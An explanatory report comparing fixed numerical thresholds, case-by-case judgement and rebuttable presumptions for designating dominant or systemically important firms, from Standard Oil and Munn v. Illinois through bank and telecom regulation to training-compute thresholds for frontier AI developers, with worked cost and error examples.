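# Formal thresholds and case-by-case judgement in designating dominant or systemically important firms, from industrial monopolies to frontier AI developers

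## What it means for the law to single out a firm

Designation is the legal act or rule that places a firm, service or AI model in a class with extra duties. Most business law, including the rules on contract, fraud and workplace safety, applies to firms of any size without designation. But competition law prohibits some conduct by dominant firms that it allows from their smaller rivals. Banking regulators make the largest banks hold more capital against losses, the European Union puts special obligations on a few digital platforms, and since 2023 several governments have written duties for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. To decide which firms, services or models to designate, regulators have used fixed numerical thresholds, the judgement of officials and courts, and mixtures of the two, and the argument over which works best is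 much older than AI.

### Two reasons for extra duties

The older reason for singling out a firm is market power. A firm whose customers have nowhere else to go can charge more, let quality slip, or use its position to keep rivals out. European law calls such a firm dominant, and US law says it has monopoly power. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's ban on abuse of dominance, describe dominance as economic strength that lets a firm act, to an appreciable extent, independently of competitors and customers. A firm may lawfully become dominant by being good at its business, but it then has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. A refusal to supply or a bundled sale can therefore be lawful for a small company and unlawful for a dominant one. The Commission adds that market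 power is a matter of degree, but that at any given time a firm either is dominant in a market or is not. Every designation regime has some form of this difficulty, because it bases a yes-or-no legal status on a property that varies by degree.

Systemic importance is a different concern. A firm is systemically important when its failure or misconduct would cause serious harm well beyond its own customers and owners. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, explains the reasoning in *Global systemically important banks* (2019). A bank deciding how much risk to take considers its own possible losses but not those its collapse would inflict on everyone else. If lenders also expect a government rescue, they stop watching the bank closely, and it may take still more risk. The Committee therefore measures how much damage a bank's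 failure would do, not how likely it is to fail, so even a very cautious bank can rank as highly systemic.

The two properties often go together, but they need not. Hilti, a Liechtenstein company, made nail guns for builders, along with the nails and cartridge strips they used. In 1987 the European Commission found it dominant in those products and fined it 6 million ECU (the euro's predecessor), partly for tying sales of its nails to sales of its cartridge strips. The Court of First Instance's *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991) treated a market share of between 70 and 80 percent as evidence of dominance in itself. Yet Hilti's worldwide turnover in 1986 was only 1,429 million Swiss francs, according to the Commission's decision. Had it closed overnight, builders could have drilled holes and fitted bolts, as they did before nail guns existed. Construction would have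 slowed for a while, but probably few people outside the trade would have suffered much.

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity firm, is the reverse case. In July 2024 it sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* cites a Microsoft estimate that this was less than one percent of all Windows machines, yet the crash halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies. CrowdStrike was far from dominant by market share, the usual measure. MSSP Alert's *CrowdStrike Big in the Enterprise But a Newbie Among MSSPs, MSPs* reports that the research firm Gartner put its share of the market for protecting computers and other devices at 14.7 percent, against 40.2 percent for Microsoft. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What We Can Learn from the 2024 CrowdStrike Outage*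 (2025) gives 18 percent. Both estimates of CrowdStrike's share are well below 40 percent, the level under which the European Commission considers dominance generally unlikely. The damage spread because CrowdStrike's customers were disproportionately large enterprises, on which many other people depended. The firm's share might look bigger in a narrower market, such as security software for very large organisations, but pricing power was not what stranded passengers that week.

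Market share does contribute to systemic importance when it makes a firm hard to replace. If a bank that handled a large part of the world's payments failed, its customers would struggle to find a replacement, so the Basel Committee includes "substitutability" among its five categories of systemic importance. But when the Committee ran the scoring on three years of data, banks that dominated payments, underwriting and the safekeeping of assets scored higher than it had intended, so it capped the category. A law meant to prevent systemic harm can use market share as one ingredient but should not rely on it alone.

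### Three designs

The simplest design is a fixed threshold, where a number alone determines whether the law applies. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government about any AI model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. No official had to find that the model was dangerous, and a company could not avoid the requirement by showing that it was harmless. Lawyers call this kind of provision a rule, in contrast to a standard, which is a general test whose content a decision-maker supplies when a case arises. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases an economic analysis on that difference in timing.

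Case-by-case judgement applies a standard. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of US financial regulators, may place a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress, or the nature of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. According to FSOC's *The Financial Stability Oversight Council's Proposed Interpretive Guidance* (2023), the statute requires the Council to consider size, concentration, interconnectedness and several other features, but no figure for any of them is decisive. The Council therefore has room to interpret the test, and its interpretation changed between 2019 and 2023 even though Congress had not rewritten the statute. In 2023 it took a "threat to financial stability" to mean events that could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support economic activity, and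 it rejected its 2019 interpretation as "inappropriately high", as the law firm Davis Polk (2023) reported.

A rebuttable presumption combines a numerical threshold with case-by-case judgement. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) defines a "gatekeeper" as a company that has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched position. It presumes that a company meets this description if it passes certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU for the service in question. A company that passes them may still argue that, exceptionally, it does not fit the description, but the burden is on the company to show this. The Commission may also designate a company that falls short of the thresholds, but it must first investigate and show that the company fits the description.

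Actual regimes do not always fit one type. The Basel Committee's method is close to a fixed threshold. It scores each bank by its average share of the activity of a large sample of banks, and lists any bank that scores above 130 basis points (1.3 percent). Supervisors may override the result, but the Committee expects them to do so rarely. Dominance under Article 102 remains a judgement on several factors, but a market share of 50 percent or more, held over time, is by itself evidence of dominance unless the circumstances are exceptional, which brings the test somewhat closer to a presumption.

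### Two ways to be wrong

A designation regime over-includes when it covers a firm that does not pose the problem, and under-includes when it misses one that does. Over-inclusion uses up the firm's money and staff time, may discourage it from doing useful things, and occupies regulators who could be looking elsewhere. Under-inclusion allows harm that the extra duties would have prevented. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Error Costs* explains that antitrust scholars weigh both kinds of error together with the expense of running the system, including gathering evidence. That expense matters here because case-by-case judgement costs more than applying a formal threshold.

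To illustrate the trade-off, suppose ten firms, A to J, have annual revenues of 100, 80, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 15, 10 and 5 billion dollars. Suppose also that we know for certain that only A, B, D and G are systemically important. The law, however, uses only revenue and covers every firm at or above a threshold.

| Threshold ($ billion) | Firms covered | Over-inclusions | Under-inclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
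| 90 | A | 0 | 3 |
| 70 | A–B | 0 | 2 |
| 55 | A–C | 1 | 2 |
| 45 | A–D | 1 | 1 |
| 35 | A–E | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | A–F | 3 | 1 |
| 18 | A–G | 3 | 0 |
| None | A–J | 6 | 0 |

No threshold classifies every firm correctly, because G matters and the larger C, E and F do not. Revenue is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the law is meant to target, and moving the threshold cannot correct a proxy that ranks firms in the wrong order. Thresholds of 70 and 45 produce two errors each, so the choice between them depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose missing a firm does *k* times as much harm as including one needlessly. Total harm is then the number of over-inclusions plus *k* times the number of under-inclusions, which comes to 2*k* at a threshold of 70, 1 + *k* at 45, and 3 at 18. The best threshold is therefore 70 if *k* is below 1, 45 if *k* is between 1 and 2, and 18 if *k* is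 above 2.

The design of a designation rule depends partly on the harm it is meant to prevent. An overcharged builder can wait for the competition authority to act, but a banking collapse is harder to repair. There is therefore reason to set a lower threshold in a law against systemic harm, and to accept that more firms will be designated unnecessarily.

Case-by-case judgement could in principle sort all ten firms correctly, but it would take ten investigations. A presumption might need fewer. If the line is set at 45, C can prove that it is harmless and the authority can designate G despite its being below the line, so two proceedings correct both errors. A right of rebuttal alone would help C but leave G undesignated. Alternatively, the line could be set at 18, and the authority would hear rebuttals from C, E and F. All of this assumes that the authority decides correctly, and in practice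 nobody has a list of the truly important firms to check its decisions against.

### What the law designates

So far this report has used "firm" to mean several different things. A finding of dominance applies to a firm in a particular market, which can be as small as a single port, and the same firm may not be dominant in a neighbouring market. Bank supervisors score the consolidated group, meaning the parent company and its subsidiaries. The European Union also counts all companies under common control, whatever their legal status, when it designates a gatekeeper, but the obligations apply only to particular services, which the Commission lists in each decision. A gatekeeper may therefore have duties for its search engine but none for an unlisted product. Regulators can also set rules for an activity, whoever carries it out. A later FSOC proposal, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell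 has described, would have the Council try this first and designate a company only where rules on the activity did not deal with the risk.

In AI, the law may single out a model rather than a firm. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models and puts the resulting duties on the companies that provide them. Some other AI statutes also use the developer's revenue as a criterion.

Whether a law covers a firm can depend on the unit it measures. Suppose a law sets a revenue threshold of $45 billion, and a group has three subsidiaries with revenues of $40 billion each. The law covers none of them if it counts each company separately, but it covers the group, with revenues of $120 billion, if it counts affiliates together. Similarly, a developer with five models, each a little below a training threshold, has no obligations under a rule that applies to individual models, however much it has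 spent on all five.

### Training compute

The AI thresholds mostly count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres when they wrote, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, 10,000 such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs take longer because chips do not keep up their rated speed. Heim and Koessler also report that the compute used to train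 large models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, it takes about twenty months to grow tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

What counts towards the total is disputed. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent in the cases they knew of in 2024. A recital of the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" but still recommends building on it because it is relatively easy to measure.

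### Where the approaches part

The choice between a number, a judgement and a mixture of the two depends on four questions. The first is how accurate the proxy is, or, in the example of the ten firms, how often a C outranks a G. The second is whether companies can avoid the threshold by stopping just short of it or by rearranging themselves on paper. The third is what resources judgement requires, and whether its results survive delay, litigation and a change of government. The fourth is who has the legal power to change the threshold as conditions change. If the largest training run in the world just reaches a threshold today, and compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest run two years from now will be sixteen times the threshold.

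## The case for judgement: how regulators of industry looked past legal form

The owners of a business can usually change the legal unit that a threshold measures. They can split a company in two, put its shares in a trust, or move its assets into a new company in another state, none of which gives customers a new supplier. An official who asks what the business controls should therefore reach the same answer before and after a reorganisation, whereas a threshold applied to each company may give different answers. This is the main argument for case-by-case judgement, and some of the best evidence for it comes from the American oil refining industry.

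### Trusts and holding companies

John D. Rockefeller and his partners put one business through four legal forms in about thirty years. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911), they ran three partnerships until 1870, when they moved the business into an Ohio corporation. In 1882 they formed a trust, in which nine trustees took the stock of forty companies, issued certificates in exchange, and managed the whole business. Ohio's supreme court declared the trust agreement void in 1892. The trustees, who controlled 84 companies, then gave up their stock in 64 of them, but the federal government alleged that they had merely passed it to some of the other 20. In 1899 the owners raised the capital of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged its shares for those of the other companies.

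A law that applied only to trusts would not have covered the business in 1875 or 1900. A threshold of $50 million in capital per company would not have covered any of its companies in 1888, when the largest on the government's list of those the trustees wholly or partly owned had a capital of about $25 million.

Congress wrote a standard into the Sherman Act of 1890, which banned monopolising and every "combination in the form of trust or otherwise" that restrained trade between the states. The words "or otherwise" left judges free to examine any new arrangement that owners might devise.

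Standard Oil's lawyers replied, with some force, that the same people had always owned all the companies, so the exchange of shares in 1899 combined nothing that had been separate. Companies with common owners were never going to compete, they said, so it was a fiction to call them potential rivals. In effect, the lawyers were also asking the Court to look past legal form and see one business that had grown over time.

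The Court did see one business, but it drew a different conclusion. It held that putting so much of the industry under one control raised a presumption that the owners meant to keep their dominance by something other than normal growth. Their conduct settled the matter, because they had absorbed the means of transport and divided the country into sales districts, with one company of the group in each. The Court also noted their "tardiness or reluctance" in obeying the Ohio decision. The group produced very little crude oil, so a threshold based on crude output would have cleared it. The Court dismissed the objection about low output because whoever controlled refining would also have power over the crude.

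The government had alleged that the group controlled 90 percent of the oil business by 1882, but the Court did not name a share that would have been enough. The trial court also dismissed the case against 33 companies, including 16 natural gas companies, because nobody had proved that they took part in the combination. The case took four and a half years from the government's complaint to the Supreme Court's decision, and its record ran to 23 volumes and about 12,000 pages. UPI's *Supreme Court decision breaking up Standard Oil* (1911) reported that the Court had ordered the company's dissolution within six months.

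This was a lawsuit over a violation, not a designation that imposes future duties. But much of the case depended on whether dozens of companies were really one, and a regulator that designates firms has to answer the same question.

The Court had already faced that question in a railway case. The Great Northern and the Northern Pacific ran parallel lines between the Great Lakes and the Pacific. In 1896 the Court stopped a plan to put them under common control, because Minnesota law forbade railways to consolidate with competing lines. Five years later James J. Hill, J. Pierpont Morgan and their associates formed the Northern Securities Company in New Jersey. It exchanged its own shares for more than nine-tenths of the stock of the Northern Pacific and more than three-quarters of the stock of the Great Northern. The two railways remained legally separate companies, and Northern Securities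 did not operate a railway itself.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Northern Securities Company v. United States* (1904), Justice Harlan, writing for four justices, called the holding company the mere "custodian" of the railways' stock. The railways' shareholders, he wrote, had "disappeared, as such, for the moment, but immediately reappeared" as shareholders of the holding company, and they would now ensure that the two lines did not compete. He thought the arrangement was a "trust" under the Sherman Act, but even if it was not, it was a combination in restraint of trade, which was enough to violate the Act. Justice Brewer supplied the fifth vote in a narrower opinion, and four justices dissented.

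### Businesses "affected with a public interest"

When deciding whether states could single out a business, American courts considered how far the public depended on it as well as whether it controlled a market. In the 1870s Illinois set maximum charges for storing grain in warehouses that mixed the grain of different owners, but only in places with at least 100,000 inhabitants. This was a crude threshold, based on the size of the town rather than the firm. Munn and Scott, who owned a Chicago warehouse, objected that a state could not fix the price of a private service at all.

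In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), Chief Justice Waite of the U.S. Supreme Court relied on a principle from Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge. When private property is "affected with a public interest", its owner can no longer treat it as purely private. Hale had written that a man may charge what he likes at his own wharf, but that his charges must be reasonable if it is the only wharf in the port.

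Waite then had to show that the grain warehouses were like the wharf. His full opinion, reproduced by OpenJurist, gives the facts he relied on. Grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The warehouses stood between the harbour and the railway tracks and moved the grain between them by steam power. Nine firms controlled all fourteen warehouses, which had about thirty owners, and every January the warehouses published the storage rates they had agreed for the year. Waite called this a "virtual" monopoly and said that the owners stood, in their own lawyer's phrase, in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed.

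Nine firms sharing a trade have an average share of 11 percent, so an authority that measured each firm's share separately might well have found none to designate. These firms were powerful because of where their buildings stood and because they set prices together. No formula limited Waite, so he could take both into account. He conceded that the business was new, that it had grown quickly, and that nobody could point to an earlier statute quite like this one, but he thought an old principle could cover a new trade. A legislature that had listed ferries, mills and inns, with a numerical threshold for each, would have had to pass a new law for grain elevators.

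For the next fifty years it remained unclear which businesses the public interest affected, and a firm could not be sure of its status until judges had ruled on it. According to the syllabus of *Tyson v. Banton* (1927) on Justia, a legislature's declaration of public interest did not bind the courts, and judges should confine the language of *Munn* to the facts of that case. In 1932 the Court refused to let Oklahoma regulate the ice trade, explaining that making ice was as private a business as that of "the grocer, the dairyman, the butcher" (quoted in vLex's *Nebbia v. New York*).

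New York's Milk Control Board set a minimum price of nine cents a quart for milk sold in shops. The state convicted Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, of selling two bottles for less. He argued that the state could fix prices only for public utilities and monopolies, and that the milk trade was neither. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the milk trade was neither a public utility nor a monopoly, but upheld his conviction.

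The Court held that there was "no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest". It read the "virtual monopoly" in *Munn* (1877) as meaning only that the warehouse was strategically placed and that many people found it highly inconvenient to deal with anyone else. The Court cited a North Dakota case in which it had upheld price limits for grain elevators, although about 600 of them stood along a single railway line and the defendant had two rivals at his own station. It had also allowed a state to regulate fire insurance, because nearly everyone needed it and the insurers followed a common schedule of rates. From then on, a court would ask only whether a law was arbitrary, discriminatory or plainly irrelevant to a policy that the legislature was free to adopt.

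*Nebbia* is awkward evidence for case-by-case judgement because it shows how far a flexible test can stretch. New York did have some reason to stretch it. A legislative inquiry had found that price-cutting by shops was pushing farmers' income below the cost of production. No single shop was large enough to do this, so a search for the important firms would have found none. But a phrase that means only that an industry "for adequate reason, is subject to control" hardly limits what a legislature may do. Nebbia's own summary of the law, which Justice McReynolds quoted in his dissent, was that three officials decided by majority vote what counted as a low price. The Court had kept the flexibility of *Munn* but had mostly given up its close examination of what the firms controlled.

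### The holding-company law of 1935

A year after *Nebbia*, Congress tried to combine that kind of scrutiny with a numerical threshold. Financiers had built electricity companies into pyramids, in which one holding company owned part of another, which owned part of a third. Suppose that 20 percent of the votes is enough to control a company whose other shareholders are small and scattered. A firm at the top of three such layers controls the power station at the bottom with an economic stake of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Looking only at the power station's direct owners would not reveal that firm's control.

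The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 began with a voting-share test. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions; application of chapter* (1997), a company that held 10 percent or more of the voting shares of a gas or electricity company was a holding company, with the duties of one. Indirect holdings counted, as did a 10 percent holding in another holding company, so a company could not avoid the test by adding layers of ownership. A company above the threshold could ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to release it, but it had to satisfy the SEC that it did not control the utility, that nobody else controlled the utility through it, and that it did not have the kind of "controlling influence" over the utility's management or policies that called for regulation.

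The SEC could also use the phrase to designate a person who held less than 10 percent, or nothing at all, if it found that the person exercised such an influence, alone or through an understanding with others. But here it was up to the SEC to act, by giving notice, offering a hearing and issuing an order, which could not take effect for at least thirty days. If the circumstances changed, it had to revoke the order.

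The SEC's dealings with American Gas and Electric, a group that supplied about 830,000 customers in nine states, show what such an inquiry involved. A much larger holding company, Electric Bond and Share, held 17.51 percent of its votes, so American Gas was a subsidiary under the 10 percent test. It applied for release from that status, the SEC refused, and American Gas went to court. Rutledge's opinion in *American Gas & Electric Co. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* sets out the evidence at length.

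The SEC first considered how American Gas's shares were held and voted. The company had almost 20,000 other shareholders, none of whom held as much as 4 percent. Many did not vote, so Bond and Share's 17.51 percent came to about a quarter of the votes at a typical meeting. More than 95 percent of the votes arrived by proxy, and from 1923 to 1938 every member of the committees that cast those proxies was an officer or director of Bond and Share or of one of its subsidiaries. The SEC also considered the companies' history and management. Bond and Share had founded American Gas in 1906 and had chosen most of its key managers. In 1940 the same man chaired both boards and drew his salary only from Bond and Share.

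American Gas replied that all this was in the past. Bond and Share had stopped handling its finances by about 1932, and since 1937 American Gas and its subsidiaries had sold some $250 million of securities without Bond and Share's help. Only two of its fifteen directors still had a formal connection with Bond and Share. It had also filed a reorganisation plan with the SEC although Bond and Share's managers had urged it not to. The SEC still thought the long relationship had left "a personnel and tradition" that made American Gas responsive to Bond and Share's wishes. It considered the disagreement over the plan minor, since the board had approved the filing unanimously.

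The case could reasonably have been decided either way. Rutledge acknowledged that a record might support a finding for or against a controlling influence, and he held that a court should accept the SEC's conclusion if it had a rational basis and followed a fair hearing. That deference made the SEC's judgement workable, but it also meant that a company in the middle of the range depended heavily on how the SEC read its history. Judgement also made the law harder to evade. Between 1935 and 1939 the president of American Gas resigned from the boards of several Bond and Share subsidiaries, which would have been enough to escape a law that counted only shared directors.

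Congress used the design again for banks. The Bank Holding Company Act (text on OpenJurist) sets the threshold at 25 percent of any class of voting shares, but lets the Federal Reserve Board designate a company below it if the Board finds a "controlling influence". Congress repealed the utility law in August 2005, seventy years after passing it (*2009 US Code*, 2009).

### How an authority establishes dominance

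Competition authorities now assess market power in a sequence of steps. They define a market, measure the firm's share of it, and ask what stops others from entering or expanding and what buyers could do if the firm raised its prices. They decide whether the firm is dominant only after these steps.

To define a market, the authority looks for the products buyers would switch to. It often imagines that one firm sells all of the product and raises the price by 5 or 10 percent. If enough buyers would switch to make the increase unprofitable, the definition is too narrow, so the authority adds the substitutes and repeats the test.

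How the market is defined can decide whether a firm counts as a monopolist. In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), usually known as *Alcoa*, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the only American producer of new aluminium ingot was a monopolist. He remarked that a share of over 90 percent was enough, that 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and that 33 percent was certainly not enough. Lawyers still quote these figures as a rough guide, but all three were Alcoa's own share under different definitions of its market.

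To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Alcoa makes 90 units of new ingot, turns 65 of them into finished goods and sells the other 25 as ingot. Importers bring in 10 units, and scrap dealers recover 40.

| What counts as the market | Alcoa's share |
|---|---|
| All new ingot | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| All new ingot and scrap | 90 / 140 = 64% |
| Ingot and scrap, without the ingot Alcoa uses itself | 25 / 75 = 33% |

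Hand chose the first definition. He reasoned that metal Alcoa used in its own factories belonged in the count because it reduced the demand for ingot from others. He excluded scrap because nearly all of it had once been Alcoa's ingot, and a producer that controls today's output also influences how much scrap will be available later.

A judge who chooses between market shares of 90 and 33 percent has a lot of power, as critics of case-by-case judgement can fairly point out. But a fixed market-share threshold would not have removed the choice. If the law had set the line at 50 percent, Hand would still have had to decide whether to count the scrap. A threshold avoids this only if it uses a measure that doesn't require defining a market, such as total revenue, and total revenue does not measure whether customers have alternatives.

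Courts can also define the market wrongly. In *United States v. Grinnell Corporation* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a supplier of burglar and fire alarms had 87 percent of the market for accredited services that monitor buildings from a central station. It excluded watchmen and alarms that only ring a bell on the premises, because many customers did not consider them adequate substitutes. Justice Fortas dissented, arguing that the majority had drawn the market to fit the defendant. Ten years earlier, the Court may have defined a market too broadly. It found that du Pont, which made almost 75 percent of American cellophane, had no monopoly because cellophane was less than 20 percent of all flexible packaging. Economists have since objected that a monopolist raises its price until buyers are about to leave. At that price even poor substitutes look like competition, so judging substitutes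 by current prices makes the market seem wider than it is.

After defining the market and measuring the firm's share, the authority examines barriers to entry and the position of buyers. The European Court of Justice followed these steps in *United Brands v Commission* (1978). United Brands, which sold Chiquita bananas, wanted the market to include all fresh fruit. The Court limited it to bananas, partly because the very young, the old and the sick eat them all year round and do not readily switch to other fruit. The Court did not think the company's 40 to 45 percent share of that market automatically gave it control, so it considered other evidence. The next largest competitor had only 16 percent. United Brands owned plantations and a fleet of refrigerated ships, which a newcomer would have needed very large investments to match. Its advertising had made Chiquita a brand that distributors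 could hardly do without. The Court concluded from these facts together that the company was dominant, even though it faced lively price competition and had at times lost money.

A year later, in *Hoffmann-La Roche v Commission* (1979), the same court laid down the rule on very large shares that the Court of First Instance later applied to Hilti. German and British legislators have gone further and written share figures into statutes. For smaller shares, however, the Court examined the facts of each market, and it treated each group of vitamins as a separate market. In vitamin A, Roche had 47 percent while its competitors had 27, 18, 7 and 1 percent, and the Court found it dominant because its share was as large as the next two together. In vitamin B3, the Court found that the Commission had not proved dominance and annulled that part of the decision. Roche was the largest vitamin producer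 in the world, but the Court did not accept that overall size established its position in any one vitamin. A threshold based on the group's turnover could not have distinguished between these markets.

American courts must also decide how a firm gained or kept its monopoly power, a question European law leaves out at this stage. Under *Grinnell*, a firm with monopoly power breaks the law only if it acquired or kept that power wilfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or historical accident. A regulator deciding only which firms should carry extra duties can skip this question, so its task is easier than a court's in an American monopoly trial.

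### Deconcentration in occupied Japan and Germany

After the Second World War the American occupation authorities tried to apply judgements of this kind to whole economies. In Japan they had already begun to dissolve the holding companies of the zaibatsu, the family-controlled business groups, when the Japanese parliament passed Law No. 207 under American pressure in December 1947. The law was meant to deal with the large operating companies that remained. Under its test, which had no size threshold, a company was an excessive concentration if its size in one industry, or its combined position in several, restricted competition or made it hard for others to do business independently.

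In February 1948 the commission in charge designated 325 companies. It eventually reorganised 18 of them, splitting up only 11. Dai Nippon Beer and Japan's largest steelmaker, for example, each became two companies.

The list shrank mainly because American policy changed. As the Cold War set in, officials in Washington wanted Japan to recover and stop depending on American aid, and critics in Congress and business attacked the programme as a threat to private enterprise. In 1948 the Army sent a review board of five Americans, who asked for much clearer evidence that a company was restricting competition before they would agree to break it up. Some of the 325 companies on the list probably never belonged there, since nobody could have studied them all properly in two months. The legal standard was broad enough that the commission could designate too many companies at first and the board could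 later release nearly all of them without parliament amending the law.

The American zone of Germany offers a partial test of whether a numerical threshold would have worked better. Military Government Law No. 56, of February 1947, also banned excessive concentrations of economic power, but it singled out enterprises with more than 10,000 employees for examination as presumptive cases. American officials had wanted a firm limit on size, while the British preferred to look at each enterprise separately. Even with this threshold, officials broke up few companies, and in 1949 a committee appointed by the US Army criticised the failure to carry out the law. As in Japan, recovery had become more important than deconcentration.

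This suggests that a numerical threshold offers little protection when the officials who have to act on it no longer want to. It does not show how an automatic threshold would have fared, because the 10,000-employee test only started an examination. The number of employees was also the wrong measure for some purposes. The nine firms that controlled access to Chicago's grain trade would surely have fallen far below the threshold.

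### Telephone companies

Telecommunications regulators have used judgement for longer and with less controversy. From 1980 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classed long-distance carriers as dominant if they had market power, which it defined as the power to control prices. Dominant carriers had to give longer notice of their charges and justify them in more detail, while other carriers could change theirs with little formality. AT&T, which had run most of the country's telephone system, was the obvious dominant carrier.

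In October 1995 the FCC released AT&T from dominant status in the domestic long-distance market. AT&T's share of revenue had fallen from about 90 percent in 1984 to about 55 percent in 1994, but it was still far larger than its nearest rival, MCI. Any plausible size threshold would have kept it classified as dominant, and so would a presumption of dominance at 50 percent of the market, unless AT&T had rebutted it. The FCC considered what would happen if AT&T raised its prices. MCI and Sprint had enough spare capacity to take on many of its customers quickly, and customers were willing to switch. As many as a fifth of residential customers changed carrier in a year. Under those conditions, a 55 percent share did not give AT&T control over prices.

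Opponents of the decision pointed out that the three large carriers had been raising their basic residential rates roughly in step. The FCC replied that any price coordination was a problem with the whole industry and did not show that AT&T had market power of its own. This answer was consistent, but it did little for households that made few calls. AT&T made temporary commitments to protect some low-income and low-volume customers.

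The European Union started with a numerical threshold and moved towards case-by-case judgement. Its Interconnection Directive of 1997, adopted as it opened its telephone markets to competition, set a presumption that an operator had "significant market power" if it held more than 25 percent of a particular telecommunications market in its area. National regulators could depart from this figure in either direction, taking into account the operator's turnover, control over access to customers, financial resources and experience.

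In 2002 the Framework Directive dropped the 25 percent test. An operator would have significant market power only if its position, alone or jointly with others, was equivalent to dominance under competition law. The legislators explained in a recital that the old definition had been effective in the early stages of opening the markets, but now had to suit "more complex and dynamic markets". The 25 percent test had worked well while nearly every national market had one former state monopoly and a few small challengers, because almost any threshold would have identified the former monopoly. But in a market with three operators of equal size, each has 33 percent, so a regulator applying the test would presume that all three have significant market power, even if they compete fiercely.

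The new test meant more work for national regulators, who had to define each market, analyse the competition in it and repeat the exercise periodically. It also meant that companies could be freed from the special obligations without shrinking. When a regulator found that a market had become effectively competitive, it had to withdraw the obligations, even from the operator with the largest share.

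## The case for fixed thresholds

The most obvious argument for a fixed threshold is that it saves regulators work. The EU's old 25 percent test, for example, spared telephone regulators much of the analysis of each market. Other arguments may matter more when only a few firms are large enough to be candidates for designation.

One advantage of a fixed threshold is that a firm can work out its own status. A company with $38 billion of revenue, growing at 10 percent a year, will pass a $45 billion threshold in two years, so it has time to hire compliance staff or change its plans. Under a general test, a firm may learn its status much later. Hoffmann-La Roche had to wait until years after the conduct in question for the European Court of Justice to settle in which vitamin markets it was dominant.

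A threshold also lets the regulator act quickly, because the regulator has to prove few facts. To show that a company's revenue is above $45 billion, it needs one set of audited accounts, not the thousands of pages of evidence in the Standard Oil case. The company can still sue, but it will have little to argue about except what counts as revenue.

Under a fixed threshold, firms of the same size receive the same treatment, and if an official exempts one, its rivals will notice. In occupied Japan, where the authorities reviewed companies case by case, outsiders had no simple way to tell which of the 325 companies they should have released. This approach also gives each firm a reason to lobby for itself, and because the firm knows more about its own business than the regulator does, it can choose which evidence to show.

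Firms can also lobby legislators over where to set the threshold. But a higher threshold would also exempt competitors of similar size, so a firm has less reason to ask for one. This protection is weaker when few firms are candidates for designation. If the largest firm has revenue of $50 billion and the next largest has $30 billion, legislators choosing between thresholds of $45 billion and $55 billion are deciding only whether to cover the largest firm.

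### When a rule is worth its cost

Kaplow argued that a rule usually costs more to create than a standard, because lawmakers must work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to use, because a company's lawyers have to guess how it applies to the company's plans, and a judge later has to decide how it applies to what the company did. A rule therefore costs less overall if people apply it often enough.

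Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule takes 30 units of work to write, because officials have to study the industry, choose a measure and settle on a figure. Checking one firm's accounts then takes 1 unit. A standard takes only 3 units to write, but each firm needs an investigation that takes 4 units. For *n* firms, the rule takes 30 + *n* units in total and the standard takes 3 + 4*n*.

| Number of firms | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
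|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 15 |
| 5 | 35 | 23 |
| 9 | 39 | 39 |
| 20 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 130 | 403 |

The rule costs 27 units more than the standard at the start but saves 3 units per firm, so the two break even at nine firms. A tax authority with a million companies to classify should therefore write a rule. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and with five firms the standard is cheaper by 12 units.

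That comparison leaves out two things that favour the rule. First, a regulator may have to apply the test to the same firm many times. If it reviews five firms every year, it will have made ten decisions by the end of the second year, and the rule will have saved enough to recover the 30 units spent on the initial study. This assumes that the threshold remains suitable. If the industry changes so much that legislators have to repeat the whole study every year, they spend another 30 units each time and the rule never recovers them.

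Second, many firms that are not serious candidates still need to know whether the law applies to them. Suppose that, besides the five candidates, twenty smaller firms are unsure whether a vaguely worded standard covers them, and each spends 1 unit on a legal opinion. The standard now costs 43 units. A fixed threshold still costs about 35 if the smaller firms can easily see that they are far below it.

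Mistakes also add to the cost of both approaches. Suppose the threshold misclassifies two firms in ten, an investigation misclassifies one in ten, and each mistake costs 10 units. The expected cost of mistakes is then 2 units per firm with the threshold and 1 with an investigation. This reduces the threshold's saving from 3 units per firm to 2, so it must be applied to at least 14 firms before its total cost is lower.

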